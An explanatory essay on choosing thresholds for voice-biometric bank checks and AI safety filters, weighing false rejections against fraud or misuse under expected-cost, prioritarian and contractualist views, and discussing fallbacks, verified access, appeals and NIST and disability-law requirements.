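Parfit takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to a suburb would benefit the healthy child a lot, and moving to a city would benefit the disabled child a little. Parfit puts the healthy child's wellbeing at 25 and the disabled child's at 9 in the suburb, compared with 20 and 10 in the city. The suburb has the higher total, but someone who holds the Priority View may choose the city.

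On the Priority View, how badly off someone is matters regardless of whether others are better off. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them. The view therefore gives no reason to reject typical customers more often just to match the smaller group's rejection rate. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that people who think inequality is bad in itself have to call this an improvement in one way, even if it benefited nobody.

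To apply the view, the bank could multiply the cost of each rejection in the smaller group by a weight. If every rejection costs $10 and the weight is 3, tightening is worthwhile only if a theft costs more than about $64,000, up from $44,000 without the weight. If a rejection causes more trouble for an ill person, a higher *R* already covers that. The weight is applied in addition because, on this view, sparing someone trouble matters more when they are worse off.

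But low scores don't show that someone is badly off. The smaller group may include a wealthy, healthy customer who enrolled 15 years ago, while a poor customer with a stable voice counts as typical. Parfit also distinguishes people whose lives are worse overall from those who are worse off at the moment or have a more urgent need. A well-off person who can't reach their money during an emergency has an urgent need, but that alone doesn't give them priority on the version of the priority view Parfit mainly discusses.

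Theft victims may deserve extra weight too. If a theft leaves them as badly off as the customers in the smaller group, and the bank also multiplies their losses by 3, the theft needed to justify tightening falls from $64,000 to about $21,000. The Priority View can therefore support a stricter threshold than the expected-cost rule, especially when criminals take people's life savings.

One objection to the view is that it doesn't specify the weight. Parfit accepts this and says we have to use our judgement. But the choice doesn't always affect the decision, which the bank can check by trying several weights. If it weights only rejections in the smaller group, thefts must be at least about $54,000 to justify tightening at a weight of 2, and about $134,000 at a weight of 10. Every weight from 1 to 10 counts against tightening if thefts are $20,000 and supports it if they are $200,000.

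Risk is a harder problem, and early discussions mostly left it out, as McCarthy notes. He defends the principle behind the Priority View but thinks the view itself fails. Nobody knows beforehand which customers a criminal will rob. Weighting customers by how well off they are now gives most future victims no extra weight, while weighting them by how well off they will be after the theft gives a lot to those who lose everything.

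### Justifying the threshold to each person

Both the expected-cost rule and the Priority View add up burdens across people, so enough small ones can outweigh a large one. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon defends the view that morality depends on what we can justify to each person. On this view, an action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject because of how it would affect their own life.

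Scanlon's earlier version compared people's objections one at a time. Someone who loses $44,000 has a far stronger objection to the bank's loose threshold than any caller has to a rejection that costs them $10. The bank would therefore have to tighten the threshold, whether it turned away 28,000 callers or 28 million. It would have to stop only when the strict threshold harmed someone about as badly as the theft, for example by permanently locking them out of their account.

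A well-known example supports this. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the case from Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and it won't be over for an hour. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching. (Bertram, during the 2006 World Cup, doubted that most people would agree.)

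Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to ignore numbers altogether. If a rescuer can save either one person or several from drowning, everyone's reasons have to count. The reasons of two people on opposite sides who face the same loss can cancel out, and the reasons left over on the larger side then decide whom to save. This works when everyone faces the same harm, but when the harms differ, somebody has to decide how many small ones equal a large one, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of that. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, counts this problem of numbers among the most difficult for theories that don't simply maximise the good.

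Scanlon's revised view also treats the two sides differently. Many small burdens can together count against rejecting a principle, but nobody can add other people's burdens to their own as a reason to reject it. The 28,000 rejected callers can't pool their $10 complaints to show that the strict threshold wrongs them. But the bank can cite their combined burdens in reply to a theft victim who complains that it kept the loose threshold. As long as every rejection is a minor nuisance, the bank may tighten the threshold. Whether it must depends on whether minor nuisances are relevant when someone else could lose their savings.

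Scanlon thinks a burden's relevance depends on the relationship and the decision as well as on the burden's size. The television company owes its viewers the match it promised them, but that obligation lapses when Jones is in agony. When the company schedules routine maintenance, it should take the number of viewers into account. Similarly, a bank owes its customers easy access to their accounts. That might not count for much against a theft that would ruin someone, but it should count against a small theft that the bank will refund.

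Under this theory, people who fail repeatedly have a stronger objection, because one person's burdens add up. A customer whose scores average 3 fails 25% of calls at a threshold of 2.33 and 54% at 3.09. With one call a month, failures rise from about three a year to more than six. Each failure may be minor, but this person can object to all of them together, and to the constant worry about whether the next call will work. Scanlon gives particular weight to being able to rely on something, as well as to each occasion when it fails.

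He also insists that an operator often has more than two options. Someone who regularly walks past a pond where children play may have to rescue them repeatedly. That burden may not excuse failing to rescue a child, but it is a good reason to want a fence or a lifeguard. Similarly, the customer who fails half of all calls has good reason to complain if the bank provides no workable fallback, even if the strict threshold is justified.

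Another version of the theory compares people's prospects before anyone knows who will be robbed or rejected. Suppose every customer is equally likely to be a target and a theft costs $44,000, the amount at which the total costs and benefits of tightening are equal. Tightening saves each customer about 28 cents per call in expected theft, but expected rejections cost a typical customer about 24 cents and a member of the smaller group about 64 cents. Typical customers therefore gain about 4 cents per call, while members of the smaller group lose about 36 cents.

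The smaller group therefore has the stronger complaint. If the bank chooses the option that minimizes the largest complaint anyone has, it should tighten only when a theft costs more than about $69,000. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that this approach, called ex-ante contractualism, explains many of our intuitions about whether to help the greatest number or those most at risk, but he doubts that it can fit all of them. The approach counts the theft of someone's savings as an expected loss of cents for each person, which may not satisfy the half-dozen people who are actually robbed.

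Critics often complain that contractualism's judgements are vague. Scanlon concedes that they can be less clear than the moral conclusions they are meant to explain, but replies that the theory at least requires people to state the reasons behind those conclusions and defend their importance. For a bank, that would mean explaining its threshold to the customer it rejects every month, which it can't do by citing an average cost per rejection.

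### Limiting catastrophic risk first

For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, a company could first set a limit on the risk it is willing to create, then choose the threshold within that limit that refuses the fewest legitimate requests. The risk limit comes first because a catastrophe may be irreversible, while a company can apologise for a false refusal and correct it. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5's biology filter, which it launched strict and loosened later.

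In the bank's case, this approach gives no answer, because even 100 successful thefts are not a catastrophe. The bank has to use one of the other methods. In the biology example, the ceiling decides almost everything:

| Share of misuse the filter must block | Threshold | Ordinary requests blocked | Biologists' requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.36 | 0.9% | 56% |
| 99% | 1.67 | 4.7% | 80% |
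| 99.9% | 0.91 | 18% | 94% |

The main objection is that the company accepts any number of false refusals to stay below the risk ceiling. Raising the share of misuse requests blocked from 99% to 99.9% stops less than one more in 100, but it blocks more than one ordinary request in eight. Only refusing everything would bring the risk to zero, so someone has to choose a ceiling. It is hard to see how they could choose sensibly without considering the harm done by false refusals.

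Supporters of a ceiling can reply that they need only a rough idea of those costs, whereas the expected-cost rule multiplies a tiny, unknown base rate by an enormous, uncertain harm, so a small change in either guess can reverse the result. That is a fair point, but to know whether a filter keeps the risk of an epidemic below a ceiling of one in a million, a company still has to estimate how many attackers there are and how much the model helps them. A ceiling on the share of misuse that gets through is easier to check, but it may have little to do with the actual risk if the same help is available elsewhere.

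The ceiling also has to cover catastrophes that refusals might cause, such as a delay to a vaccine. Otherwise, the company is limiting only the risks people would blame it for.

### Where the views agree

If a theft costs $50,000 and a rejection costs $10, whether the bank should move from 2.33 to 3.09 depends on which view it takes.

| View | Should the bank tighten? | What would change the answer |
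|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Yes, narrowly | Fewer than 88 attacks in a million attempts, or rejections that cost more than about $11.40 on average |
| Equal rejection rates | Not with one threshold for everyone | A fair way to use separate thresholds, or a matcher that works equally well for both groups |
| Priority, with a weight of 3 for the smaller group | No | Thefts that leave their victims just as badly off |
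| Justifiability to each person (Scanlon) | It may | Customers who keep failing and have no workable fallback |
| Prospects compared in advance | No | Thefts that cost more than about $69,000, or cheaper rejections for the smaller group |
| Catastrophic risk first | No answer | A risk of catastrophe |

The expected-cost rule supports tightening here, but only if the bank knows the base rate and the cost of a rejection to within about 12%, and few banks can know either that precisely. When the expected costs of the two options are this close, it makes sense to choose based on how the burden is distributed.

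On every view, a check that wrongly refuses fewer requests and misses less misuse is better, so none of the views supports choosing Llama-3-8B over Qwen-2.5-7B in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of AI models.

Choosing between Qwen and Falcon-3-7B does involve a trade-off. Qwen answered 0.16% of the harmful requests and refused 0.80% of the harmless ones, while Falcon answered 0.00% of the harmful requests but refused 9.47% of the harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and users' requests resemble the test prompts, the expected-cost rule favours Falcon only if answering a harmful request does more than about 54,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. That ratio seems far too high for most insults and stereotypes, but it could easily be realistic for serious help with a biological weapon.

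Under each of these views, rejections should also cost people as little as possible. When each rejection costs the smaller group $100, tightening is worthwhile only if a theft costs more than $134,000. If a better fallback reduces the cost of a rejection to $10, that figure drops to $44,000. Reducing this cost therefore helps the people who fail most often and makes a stricter threshold easier to justify.

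## How to reduce the burden without giving up protection

Moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, an operator needs better evidence about who is calling or asking, such as a more accurate matcher, a newer voice sample or a second form of proof. The operator then has to decide how far to reduce each kind of error.

Suppose a better matcher raises typical customers' average score from 5 to 5.5, while clones still average 4.5. If the bank keeps its threshold at 3.72, it rejects 3.8% of these customers instead of 10%, and clones get in as often as before. If it raises the threshold to 4.22, it still rejects 10%, but the share of clones that get in falls from 78% to 61%. A bank worried about fraud may well choose the second option, in which case the better matcher does nothing for the people it turns away. (If the new matcher also raises the clones' average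 to 5, the second option doesn't even stop more clones.)

### Better models and fresh enrolment

*What You Train Is What You Get* tested six ways of resetting the thresholds of voice deepfake detectors, including one that used the correct answers. The gap between men's and women's equal error rates stayed at 1.317 percentage points every time, because an equal error rate is calculated at its own threshold, whatever threshold the operator chooses. Narrowing that gap requires changing the detector itself.

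Retraining a detector can reduce the burden without giving up protection, but not reliably. Fursule and colleagues retrained two detectors with a penalty for treating the sexes unequally. For one detector, the penalty combined with separate thresholds for women and men cut the gap in their false alarm rates from 5.4 percentage points to 0.5. Its equal error rate also fell, from 28.4% to 25.9% for women and from 27.0% to 25.4% for men. For the other detector, the same penalty raised the equal error rate from 24.9% to 30.9% for women and from 21.4% to 26.5% for men. A bank would therefore have to test the retraining on its own detector.

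When someone's voice has changed, the easiest remedy may be to enrol them again with a new sample. In the invented model, illness might lower a customer's average score from 5 to 4, so that they fail 39% of the time at a threshold of 3.72. If a new sample restores the average to 5, they fail only 10% of the time, and strangers are no more likely to get in.

The Dutch cancer study supports this indirectly, though the researchers didn't test re-enrolment. Because voices partly recover after treatment, a patient who re-enrols straight after radiotherapy may need to do so again some months later. To keep up with ageing, a bank could ask every customer for a new voice sample every few years.

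Software can also update the stored sample automatically. NIST allows this for the face and fingerprint checks that its login rules cover, provided the operator sets a time limit on the updating and erases the new samples afterwards. Automatic updates suit slow changes such as ageing but do little after a sudden one, because the system can safely learn only from attempts it accepts and may now reject the customer's.

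Both methods give attackers a new opening. A cloned voice that passes the check once could shift the stored sample towards itself, and a criminal who talks staff into a re-enrolment could replace the customer's voice with their own. Before using either method, the bank therefore has to confirm the customer's identity in another way that is at least as secure as the voice check.

Re-enrolling also doesn't help Beth much, because her voice keeps changing. The bank could store samples from several good and bad days, but each one gives impostors another sample to match. Someone like her probably needs a way to prove her identity that doesn't depend on her voice.

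### Second factors and stricter checks for risky transactions

Suppose the bank loosens its voice threshold to 2.33 but also requires callers to use a phone registered to their account. Assume that 95% of genuine callers have the phone with them, attackers control it 10% of the time, and the two checks fail independently.

| | Voice only, threshold 3.72 | Voice at 2.33 plus registered phone |
|---|---|---|
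| Typical customers rejected | about 10% | about 5.4% |
| Customers who average 4.5 rejected | about 22% | about 6.4% |
| Clones accepted | about 78% | about 10% |

The combination rejects fewer customers, treats the two groups more equally and stops far more clones. Almost all of the protection against clones comes from the phone. The voice check still helps against a thief or relative who has the customer's phone but no clone of their voice, since it stops 99% of ordinary impostors.

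NIST similarly lets services use biometrics for logins only together with a physical device, partly because a face or fingerprint isn't a secret and partly because the false match rate doesn't account for deliberate impersonation.

However, the 5% of callers without a registered phone are probably much the same people each time. They may be unable to afford or use one, or may have just lost theirs. In that case, the bank has moved the burden from people whose voices have changed to people without phones, and some people belong to both groups.

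A bank can also apply its strict threshold only to the riskiest calls. Suppose that 2% of genuine calls and 90% of clone attacks ask for a payment to a new recipient, and that the bank uses a threshold of 3.72 for these calls and 2.33 for the rest. Compared with using 2.33 for every call, this stops about 180 more of every 1,000 clone attacks and turns away about 1,900 more customers per million calls. Using 3.72 for every call would instead stop about 200 more attacks and turn away about 96,000 more customers, so the targeted rule provides about 90% of the extra protection with about 2% of the extra rejections.

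Attackers will adapt if they can. A criminal might first make a harmless-looking call to change the customer's phone number, then use the new number to approve a payment. The bank therefore has to treat changes to contact details as risky too. Real customers may also need to pay a new recipient urgently, for example to put down a deposit on a flat, so each rejection on these calls probably does more harm than average.

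Operators can also look for signs of risk that don't depend on anyone's voice or face. NIST recommends that identity services check whether a phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long an account has existed, and whether a request comes from an unusual place. But these checks may flag people who have just moved house, replaced a phone or arrived from abroad. NIST acknowledges that results vary by applicant, and it requires services to give people a way to resolve problems with the checks.

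### Separate thresholds for different groups

In *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive Thresholding*, Jain and Wang (2021) tested whether a voice check works better with a different threshold for each group. They measured how often the check accepted strangers at each threshold (the false acceptance rate), found the threshold for each group that made this rate equal across groups, and compared this with using the strictest of those thresholds for everyone.

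| Group | False acceptance rate allowed | False rejection rate with own threshold | False rejection rate with strictest group's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Children in grades 6–7 | 10% | 38% | 75% |
| Children in grades 8–10 | 10% | 8% | 83% |

Keeping false acceptances to 1% required a threshold of 0.34 for women and 0.30 for men. The difference remained when Jain and Wang trained a second matcher on equal numbers of men and women. The results for children are much more dramatic, but the matcher was trained without any children's data, and the allowed false acceptance rate was ten times as high.

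The study is small, with 40 adults and 100 children, and it didn't test the effects of illness, accent or age among adults. It also doesn't show that separate thresholds help the groups the matcher serves worst. Women and the youngest children gain nothing, because their separate threshold is the same as the common one. If a bank had been using the men's threshold for everyone, separate thresholds would protect women better but also reject them more often.

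Jain and Wang's method equalises false acceptances, so no group is easier for strangers to impersonate. The equal opportunity condition instead equalises false rejections, which gives the group with lower scores a looser threshold that attackers can target.

In the earlier example, lowering the smaller group's threshold from 3.09 to 2.59 spared it about 5,100 rejections and let in only about 0.5 more clones, because just 10 of the 100 clones targeted that group. If attackers learnt of the rule and aimed all 100 clones at the group, the change would let in about 5 more. At $10 per rejection, the lower threshold would then be worthwhile only if each theft cost less than about $10,000, down from $100,000.

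Separate thresholds also require the bank to know which group a customer belongs to. Jain and Wang point out that banks often hold customers' age and sex already. Where an operator doesn't, they propose inferring these traits from the voice, and their small classifier correctly identified the sex of all 40 adults from numbers the matcher had already computed. Inferring illness this way would be far more intrusive, and many customers might not want their bank to know. To choose the threshold safely, the bank would have to use its own records rather than the caller's voice, since an attacker could make a clone sound like someone in the lenient group.

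NIST requires one fixed threshold for everyone, which rules out setting different thresholds for different groups. Elsewhere, whether this is allowed may depend on the trait that defines the group. Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally forbids businesses to treat men and women differently, but allows them to treat disabled people more favourably than others. A British bank could therefore probably loosen the threshold for customers with a speech disorder more easily than it could set different thresholds for men and women. Offering customers with a speech disorder a physical security key instead would avoid the extra fraud risk of a looser threshold.

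### Fallbacks and human review

Every check will still reject some legitimate users, so the fallback offered to them matters a lot. A fallback is equal to the main route if it takes about as long, is as respectful to users, and is no easier for criminals to abuse.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. NIST recommends that organisations track how long each route takes, how many people fail or abandon it, and how quickly they resolve complaints. A bank could use these figures to compare a customer who passes the voice check in ten seconds with one who waits half an hour for an agent. NIST also suggests bringing the service to people, for instance at a post office or in their home.

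Some fallbacks are slow by design. People can prove their identity without biometrics by returning a code sent by post, which NIST allows to remain valid for 21 days when it is sent to an address in the mainland US. That doesn't help someone who needs money today or has no fixed address. NIST also allows codes that let people start online and finish in person without starting over, which would help applicants who can't complete a camera check in one sitting.

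Respect is harder to measure, but some failures to show it are obvious. A service can let people choose the fallback in advance, so they don't have to fail a face scan each time to reach it. It can also tell them it couldn't confirm their identity, rather than that it detected fraud. The traveller who dreads comments about their face at the passport gate needs a short queue and staff who know how to behave.

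The strongest objection to easy fallbacks is that attackers will use whichever route is weakest, and an attacker who can go straight to the fallback doesn't need to make a voice clone. Tightening the voice check to 3.72 stops about 200 more clones in every 1,000. If the fallback lets in 30% of those, tightening stops only about 140. If it lets in 90%, tightening stops about 20, while customers still face all the extra rejections.

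NIST requires organisations to guard their complaint and recovery procedures against identity fraud. A fallback can be at least as secure as the check it replaces. A security key or a visit to a branch, for example, may well stop more voice clones than a voice check. NIST considers codes sent by post a reasonable deterrent to large-scale attacks, although relatives and others close to the applicant can intercept them.

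The bank can also limit what customers can do after using the fallback. A customer who answers a few questions could see their balance and pay their usual bills at once, but would need stronger proof of identity to pay a new recipient. Most rejected customers would then get what they called for, and a criminal would gain little from using the fallback.

Human reviewers need better evidence than the machine had, since people are poor at telling real recordings from fakes by ear. NIST describes "trusted referees", trained staff who can consider someone's circumstances and other documents. It lists older people, disabled people, homeless people and victims of identity theft among those who may need one. Referees must be trained to compare faces and to spot forged documents and signs of coercion, and their skills must be reviewed every year.

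NIST also encourages services to let someone vouch for the applicant. That could help a person with no usable documents, but not one who has nobody to ask. For adults, NIST recommends both kinds of help but doesn't require either.

### Partial answers and appeals for AI models

Unlike a voice check, an AI model can grant part of a request. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, a user asks for a working attack on a known flaw in web software. The model may decline to write the attack but offer a scanner that finds vulnerable versions, or rules for spotting attacks in a server's logs. A defender who only wants to know whether their systems are at risk loses little, but one who has to prove that the flaw is exploitable still has to find another way to do so.

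Anthropic often passes a blocked request to a less capable model, as it did with biology questions sent to Fable 5. This makes a false refusal less of a burden on users without loosening the filter. But the weaker model also has to be safe for these requests, because attackers' blocked requests are passed to it too. Anthropic blocks some higher-risk requests outright, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

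Users can object to a refusal only if they can see it. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced AI models. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company explains that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives. It then decided that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and began telling users whenever it switched them to another model. The argument for secrecy has some merit, but a user who doesn't know about the switch may trust a worse answer and has no reason to appeal.

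Anthropic (2026) offers security professionals it has approved a form for disputing a particular block. Staff review the case and use it to improve the filter. Some work, such as developing ransomware, stays blocked regardless. OpenAI asks approved users to contact support if it blocks a clearly defensive request.

Such an appeal helps future users more than the person making it, who may need an answer within the hour. It also works only for people who already have approval and know how to describe their case. A student whose biology question is refused will probably just try another model, and the company may never learn of its mistake.

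### Verified access for professionals

Verification gives a company what the text of a request can't, which is evidence about who is asking. In the earlier filter example, a threshold of 2.33 blocks 57% of virus researchers' requests. Suppose verified researchers misuse the model only a hundredth as often as other people who send similar requests. The expected-cost rule then raises their threshold by

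ln(100) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.1

where 1.5 is the difference between the average scores of misuse and of researchers' requests. At the new threshold of 5.4, the filter blocks only 0.2% of the verified researchers' requests. But it also blocks only 8% of misuse by anyone who gets through verification, compared with 95% before, so almost all the protection now depends on the verification.

The largest current programmes cover cybersecurity, so they wouldn't help a virologist. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, and individuals can apply only for the lowest, called Defense Access. The company aims to reply within seven business days. It considers the applicant's work, whether it can confirm their identity, and how well they protect their accounts. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. By default, it retains data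 to look for misuse after approval.

OpenAI has two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and individuals can apply only for Blue. On the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users get the same refusals as everyone else, while organisations with Red get fewer. An independent researcher may therefore have to use an older model for the same work that a company's security team can do on a newer one.

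These programmes can also bring back the burden of biometric checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells applicants to have a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera for a possible live selfie. The company doesn't accept digital driving licences or temporary paper documents. Applicants get several tries and can then ask for help through a form. OpenAI's check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key.

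A blind security researcher who can't line up the document, or a researcher whose face the software doesn't recognise, could stay blocked by one automated check because they failed another. In the GSA study, the best of the five products rejected about one legitimate user in ten. The companies' own checks may reject fewer, and a second try will help many people, but not those who fail every time.

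OpenAI may offer users who fail verification another attempt, but if the account remains ineligible, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. A technical problem in the verification process also led the company to remove access from some Blue users by mistake, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of getting it back. A video call with a trained reviewer, or confirmation from an employer or professional body, would let these users verify their identity without a face scan.

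### What NIST and disability law require

NIST's guidelines for US government services set different rules for the first proof of identity and for later logins. The table combines both sets of rules.

| | First proof of identity | Login |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 or better | 1 in 10,000 or better for every group |
| False non-match rate | 1% or better | Under 5% (recommended) |
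| Gap in false non-matches | No group more than 25% worse than everyone together | No limit |
| Groups to consider | Sex, age and skin tone | Sex and skin tone |
| Route without biometrics | Recommended | Required |

In the invented model, legitimate users would have to average about 6.05 to meet both error-rate limits for first proof of identity, compared with 5.4 for the login limits. The 25% rule is stricter still, because if the overall false non-match rate is 1%, a group that averages even a tenth of a point less than everyone else fails it.

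But these limits cover only the matching step. A document check may reject up to 10% of genuine documents and still comply. For liveness checks, NIST requires that fewer than 7% of attacks get through, but sets no limit on how many real people are rejected. A service could therefore meet every numerical requirement and still turn away more than one legitimate applicant in ten.

Disabled people are also missing from the groups that services must consider. Disability law partly fills that gap, though it imposes duties to individuals rather than regulating error rates. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments when a practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, and forbids charging them for those adjustments. In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public, including banks, to make reasonable changes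 to their practices unless these would fundamentally alter the service. The European Accessibility Act, which began to apply in June 2025, requires banks to offer consumers identification and security methods that disabled people can perceive, understand and operate.

None of these laws sets a maximum false rejection rate. A bank that gives Beth a quick and respectful alternative probably complies, even if its voice check never recognises her. Whether a long wait on the phone each time counts as a reasonable alternative depends on the circumstances, and a customer may have to bring a complaint to find out.

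### Which figures would have to be public

Outsiders can check these duties only if several organisations publish their results.

| Who would publish | What they would publish |
|---|---|
| Vendors of voice, face and document checks | Both error rates for each group at one fixed threshold, with the number of people tested |
| Banks and public agencies | Rejections at each step and after each retry, the number who gave up, and the time each fallback takes |
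| AI companies | False refusals by field of work, the results and speed of appeals, and failed identity checks |

NIST already requires identity services to have independent organisations test their biometrics under conditions that resemble real use. The tests must cover differences between groups, and the services must publish at least a summary of the results. An outside body such as the Kantara Initiative could check compliance. Kantara certifies services against the NIST guidelines and has updated its criteria for the latest version, according to Biometric Update. Private certification can be less strict. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) makes testing for differences between groups optional.

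NIST recommends tracking failed steps, delays and complaints, but doesn't set the same duty to publish the figures. It also suggests an adjusted failure rate that leaves out suspected fraud. Operators would need to publish the unadjusted rate as well, because a legitimate user who gives up can look exactly like a fraudster who does.

Even complete figures would be of little use for small groups. In NIST's example, an overall false non-match rate of 0.6% means that no group's rate may exceed 0.75%. Telling those two rates apart by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 47,000 people from each group. The GSA study had 576 participants with the darkest skin, of whom about three would fail at the lower rate and four at the higher one. No tester is likely to recruit 47,000 people with ataxia. A limit on group differences therefore can't give people with rare conditions much protection,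 and they have to rely mostly on a fallback open to everyone.
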